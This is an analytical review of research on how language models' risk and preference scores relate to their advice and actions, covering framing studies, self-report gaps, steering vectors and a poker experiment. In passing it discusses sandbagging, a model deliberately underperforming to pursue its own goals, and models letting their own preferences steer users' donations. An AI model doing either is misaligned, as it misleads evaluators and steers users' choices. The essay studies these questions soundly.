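The benchmark uses only even odds, so it can't detect whether a model distorts probabilities. The token gambles involve only gains and can't be used to estimate loss aversion. The scaled certainty equivalent also depends on even odds, because only then is the distance between the payoffs, which it divides by, proportional to their standard deviation.

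The benchmark also can't separate a model's attitude to risk from how useful more of the good would be. In one answer about the pension fund, for example, Gemini chose the guaranteed return because extra money adds less to a retired teacher's life once basic needs are covered. The anchor study removes the effect of the numbers, but it can't correct for the possibility that extra teraflops, years of life and points on a school test lose value at different rates. Equally, a model that treats years of life exactly like tokens may be ignoring something that matters to patients.

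Finally, nobody knows whether a model treats any of these payoffs as real. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to convince the models that the GPU cores or the money would arrive, and they take no position on what it would mean for a model to believe it. When Opus 5 becomes more careful because tokens now determine its future behaviour, it may be protecting something it wants or writing what a careful assistant would write, and both would produce the same certainty equivalent.

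## Do the scores predict advice and action?

Someone who picks a model because it chose cautiously in coin-flip gambles presumably wants it to be cautious in real tasks too. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery answers may not predict what a model does as an agent or when safety is at stake. Their realistic scenarios don't settle this, because the model answers those as questionnaire items too.

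A direct test separately measures a model's risk score and its behavior elsewhere, such as when it advises a user or plays a game. Few researchers have measured both, so much of the evidence comes from related experiments. Comparing models is also difficult because there are so few of them. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

### The same odds in two wordings

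Framing affects advice as well as choices between abstract lotteries. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios with the help of GPT-5, 60 each about health care, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will turn out well financially, and the otherwise identical loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. Each scenario also has a neutral version, and all three versions are repeated at four probabilities from 20% to 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

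Seven models received each prompt in a separate query, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed between yes and no | Rise in risk rating with loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
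| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

Complete reversals were rare, but when a recommendation changed, the loss wording usually produced the more cautious advice. Of the 2,153 changed recommendations, 1,301 went from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together, these two shifts made up 92% of the changes.

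Randomness explains little of this. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and gave them to three of the models three times. Answers to the same wording differed in 7.1% of comparisons, and answers to opposite wordings in 34.3%. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the recommendation changed in only 6.7% of pairs. Telling the models to work out the missing probability helped less, and the recommendation changed in 22.8% of pairs. A developer could therefore avoid much of the problem by having software add the missing probability to the prompt.

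The scenarios don't measure an attitude to risk, because they omit how much the startup might pay. Without that figure, nobody can calculate an expected value, and "uncertain" is often a sensible answer. But the scenarios do show a limit of any risk score, since a single number for the model's caution can't predict advice that depends on whether the user mentions the chance of success or the chance of failure.

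### What models say about themselves

It would be cheaper to ask a model which principle it follows. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared such statements with choices in concrete cases. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23 general questions, each in 11 wordings, and then presented 124 concrete cases. Six of the questions and 39 of the cases were about risk. The gap for each principle is

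D = |share of concrete cases that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

D is the absolute difference between the rate at which a model endorses a principle and the rate at which it follows it. If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings and follows it in 5 of 10 cases, D = |0.50 − 0.82| = 0.32. The average D over all the questions was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. For risk, the average was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini.

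Some of the size of these gaps is noise, because D is never negative and chance differences don't cancel out. With so few prompts per question, a model that followed a principle half the time in both settings could have an average gap of about 0.2, which isn't far below Gemini's figure for risk. GPT-4.1's figure depends heavily on one question, where the model always endorsed a principle and never followed it. Its average gap on the other five questions is 0.36.

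A gap can also be harmless. In one case, the model chooses between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100. A variant adds that most players recently took the gamble. Both options are worth $50 on average, so a model could copy the other players and still be risk-neutral.

Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between the two sets of answers. They interpret GPT-4.1's higher values as deeper changes in its internal reasoning. However, both measures use the same counts of answers. The divergence gives much more weight to complete reversals. The size of this extra weight depends on a constant, 0.001, that the researchers add to avoid dividing by zero.

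The researchers had to leave Claude out because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions. It did choose in concrete cases, but it had stated no principle that could have predicted those choices.

#### Moving the answers without moving the choices

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added a vector to each model's internal activations, as Tak and colleagues did to induce sadness. They applied the same vector while the model answered two personality and risk questionnaires and while it played two games. In the games, a player earns more by turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further, but each card or pump risks a loss.

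The researchers built their vectors from different material and counted an effect only if it was far larger than that of random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Clear effects on the games | Clear effects on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or a personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | weak and inconsistent |

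A vector built from descriptions could thus make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it take more risks in games. Similarly, when Liu, Yang and Tam trained models on statements about risk, the models' lottery choices barely changed. The vectors built from instructions seem to be an exception, but they worked partly by pushing the model towards larger quantities. Removing such shortcuts left only 32% of the effect on the games.

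Effects didn't transfer well between the two games either. A vector built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, although both games involve deciding when to stop. Kocielnik and colleagues could also combine vectors to make a model report more risk-taking while taking fewer risks, or the reverse.

This is good evidence that a model's self-description can change without its behaviour changing. It doesn't show how well the questionnaires would rank unmodified models by their behaviour, and four small models would be too few to tell.

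### From preferences to work

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences predict their advice and actions. Risk scores need the same kind of test, but this study measured preferences among donation recipients. Five unnamed frontier models from two companies compared 72 possible recipients in pairs. The ranking derived from each model's choices agreed closely with the one it gave when asked to rank the recipients directly. In separate queries, the models then advised users about donations or did tasks that would supposedly earn money for one of the recipients.

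The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, were interested in sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A model can sandbag in pursuit of its own goals only if its preferences affect its work.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising which of two recipients to support | correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
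| Refusing to give donation advice | more refusals for less preferred recipients, 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering questions about a text correctly | positive in two models, negative in one, none in two |
| Solving multi-step tasks with tools | no significant difference in any model |

The correlations fall as the behaviour gets further from the original question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are nearly the same question, so the first row isn't surprising. Answering questions about a text has nothing to do with the recipient.

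The correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy measure how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. In the model with the higher correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

The experiment with multi-step tasks couldn't have detected such a small effect. Each model made 2,650 attempts at general assistant tasks and 800 at security challenges, half for preferred recipients. Even if all the attempts were independent, success rates would have to differ by roughly 3 to 4 percentage points on the general tasks and 6 to 7 on the security challenges to reach statistical significance. Slama and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limited statistical power. Preferences are unlikely to have a large effect on this kind of work, but they could have a small one.

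*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap in seven other models. The researchers fitted a ranking to each model's choices between outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the same work, the researchers then tested whether preferred outcomes would act as incentives in a competition, and the paper's title indicates that the outcomes did not. A coherent ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model will work harder for what it ranks highly.

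### Risk-taking at the poker table

Rong and colleagues measured risk-taking in games of no-limit Texas hold'em poker instead of using a questionnaire. Each player gets two private cards, and two players must make small bets called blinds. Everyone can then fold, match the current bet or raise it before any shared cards appear. The researchers recorded how often a model voluntarily put chips in at this stage, which they call participation, and how often it raised. Every player started with 1,000 chips, and the larger blind was 10.

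Each of six models first played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. The models differed more from one another than each did from session to session. When the six models played one another, four kept roughly the same style, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious.

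| Model | Hands won against the other models | Average chips per win, against copies | Average chips per win, against the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 28 | 163 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 25 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13% | 62 | 125 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19% | 165 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 205 | 168 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 413 | 130 |

Rong and colleagues conclude that risk profiles affect how rewards are distributed, but they don't report how much the models lost in the hands they didn't win. A player who enters more hands will usually win and lose more of them, so GPT-5.4's 31% doesn't show that the model made a profit.

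The models' style is also an imperfect measure of their attitude to risk. Folding a strong hand may reflect caution, but it may also be a mistake by a player trying to win as many chips as possible. To separate caution from poor play, researchers would have to estimate the average gain or loss from each decision. The game logs are public, so others could try this.

The same problem affects the experiments with higher stakes. Besides raising the blinds, Rong and colleagues cut one player's chips to 500 or 100. Most models entered fewer hands when they had fewer chips, while GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often. Part of this adjustment may be competent play, because the right strategy changes when a player has few chips, and the researchers also prompted the models to take stack sizes into account.

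The poker study shows that a model can have a recognisable style within one game, but it includes no lottery scores, so it can't show whether a questionnaire would have predicted that style. The benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues allows a rough comparison. GPT-5.4 was probably close to risk neutral on that benchmark, because GPT-5.1 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.29 tokens and GPT-5.6 was almost exactly neutral. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a relative of the most cautious poker player, was also close to neutral. Scores this similar would hardly have predicted such different poker styles, though the two studies didn't test the same models.

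*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with their choices in games, for preferences about money, fairness and the environment. The researchers fitted preferences to the answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where players no longer need to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.

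### What risk tests predict about people

Risk tests for people have a similar problem. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from over 579,000 people. In the table, reliability is the share of the differences between people that isn't due to random error.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation within the kind |
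|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour in a task | Choices between lotteries, pumps of a balloon | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlation over all pairs of measures was 0.17. It was about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the minimum correlation for two tests meant to measure the same thing.

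Random error limits how strongly two tests can correlate. With reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the highest expected correlation is √(r₁ × r₂). For two behavioural tasks, this limit is √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25, only slightly above the observed 0.20. For a behavioural task and an attitude question, it is √(0.25 × 0.61) = 0.39, far above the observed 0.1. Random error therefore can't explain why behavioural tasks and attitude questions correlate so weakly. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations.

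Some language models give the same lottery answer almost every time. If their scores don't predict what they do elsewhere, noise is an even less plausible explanation, and the models probably choose differently in those other settings.

*Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) tested whether risk measures predict behavior outside the laboratory, using 1,122 members of a Dutch survey panel. Each person completed one of five risk measures, including Holt and Laury's list and the three Vietnamese lists. Everyone then made artificial decisions about a portfolio, insurance and a mortgage, and answered questions about their actual insurance, employment and investments.

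The measures were related to the artificial financial decisions, and the simpler measures predicted them better than the complicated ones. None was consistently related to people's real-life decisions. With about 220 people per measure, however, a correlation below roughly 0.13 would usually have gone undetected, so weak links could still exist. Charness and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, people who called themselves willing to take risks were more likely to own stocks, be self-employed and smoke. In a British study, three risk measures were unrelated to smoking and regular saving.

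Combining many tests gives a steadier measure. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes a general factor extracted from 39 measures. This factor accounted for 61% of the variation that the statistical model explained, and seven narrower factors, such as health, traffic and choices between lotteries, accounted for the rest. People's scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 over six months. People therefore seem to have some general tendency to take risks, but a single lottery test measures it poorly.

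### When behaviour should depend on the context

Scores can predict advice and action weakly even when nothing is wrong with the model. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that consistency across contexts may be undesirable if different contexts call for different attitudes to risk.

The argument only works if the model responds to something that matters for the decision, such as whether the money at stake is game tokens or somebody's pension. Restating a 60% chance of success as a 40% chance of failure doesn't change anything relevant. A user who mentions only the failure rate may be worried, and a considerate adviser could respond to that, but the worry doesn't make the investment worse, so it is hard to see why it should change the answer from "uncertain" to "no".

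In Gu and colleagues' cases, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one person to save five is acceptable, and it had a car swerve to do so in a concrete case. It refused when swerving would hit two people. A strict utilitarian would still swerve, but many thoughtful people would hesitate more as the number of victims rises. In another pair, the model chose the more attractive partner when answering as Peter and the higher earner when answering as Kate, and it didn't mention gender when asked why. D counts both changes as deviations, although the number of victims is a much better reason to change an answer than the person's gender.

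Users are sometimes better off when a model's preference scores predict its behavior poorly. A model should answer questions equally well whichever charity benefits, so its scores should not predict the quality of its answers. The very high correlations for donation advice are more worrying, because they suggest that the model's own ranking influences where users' money goes.

Stable behaviour isn't always good. Gemini hardly changed how it played poker when the blinds rose or its chips ran low. Rong and colleagues point out that such a model might have a robust strategy or might be ignoring risks that should affect its play.

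Even if this argument is correct and a model is right to be bold with tokens and careful with pensions, its token score still reveals little about how it will handle pensions. Mikaelson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the more a model adapts to its context, the less well a controlled test predicts its choices in a new one. Evaluators can partly get around this by testing how the model's choices change with features that ought to matter, such as who bears the loss and whether anyone can reverse it. For a model that advises on pensions, that means testing pension decisions in several wordings, with the instructions and tools the model will have at work.
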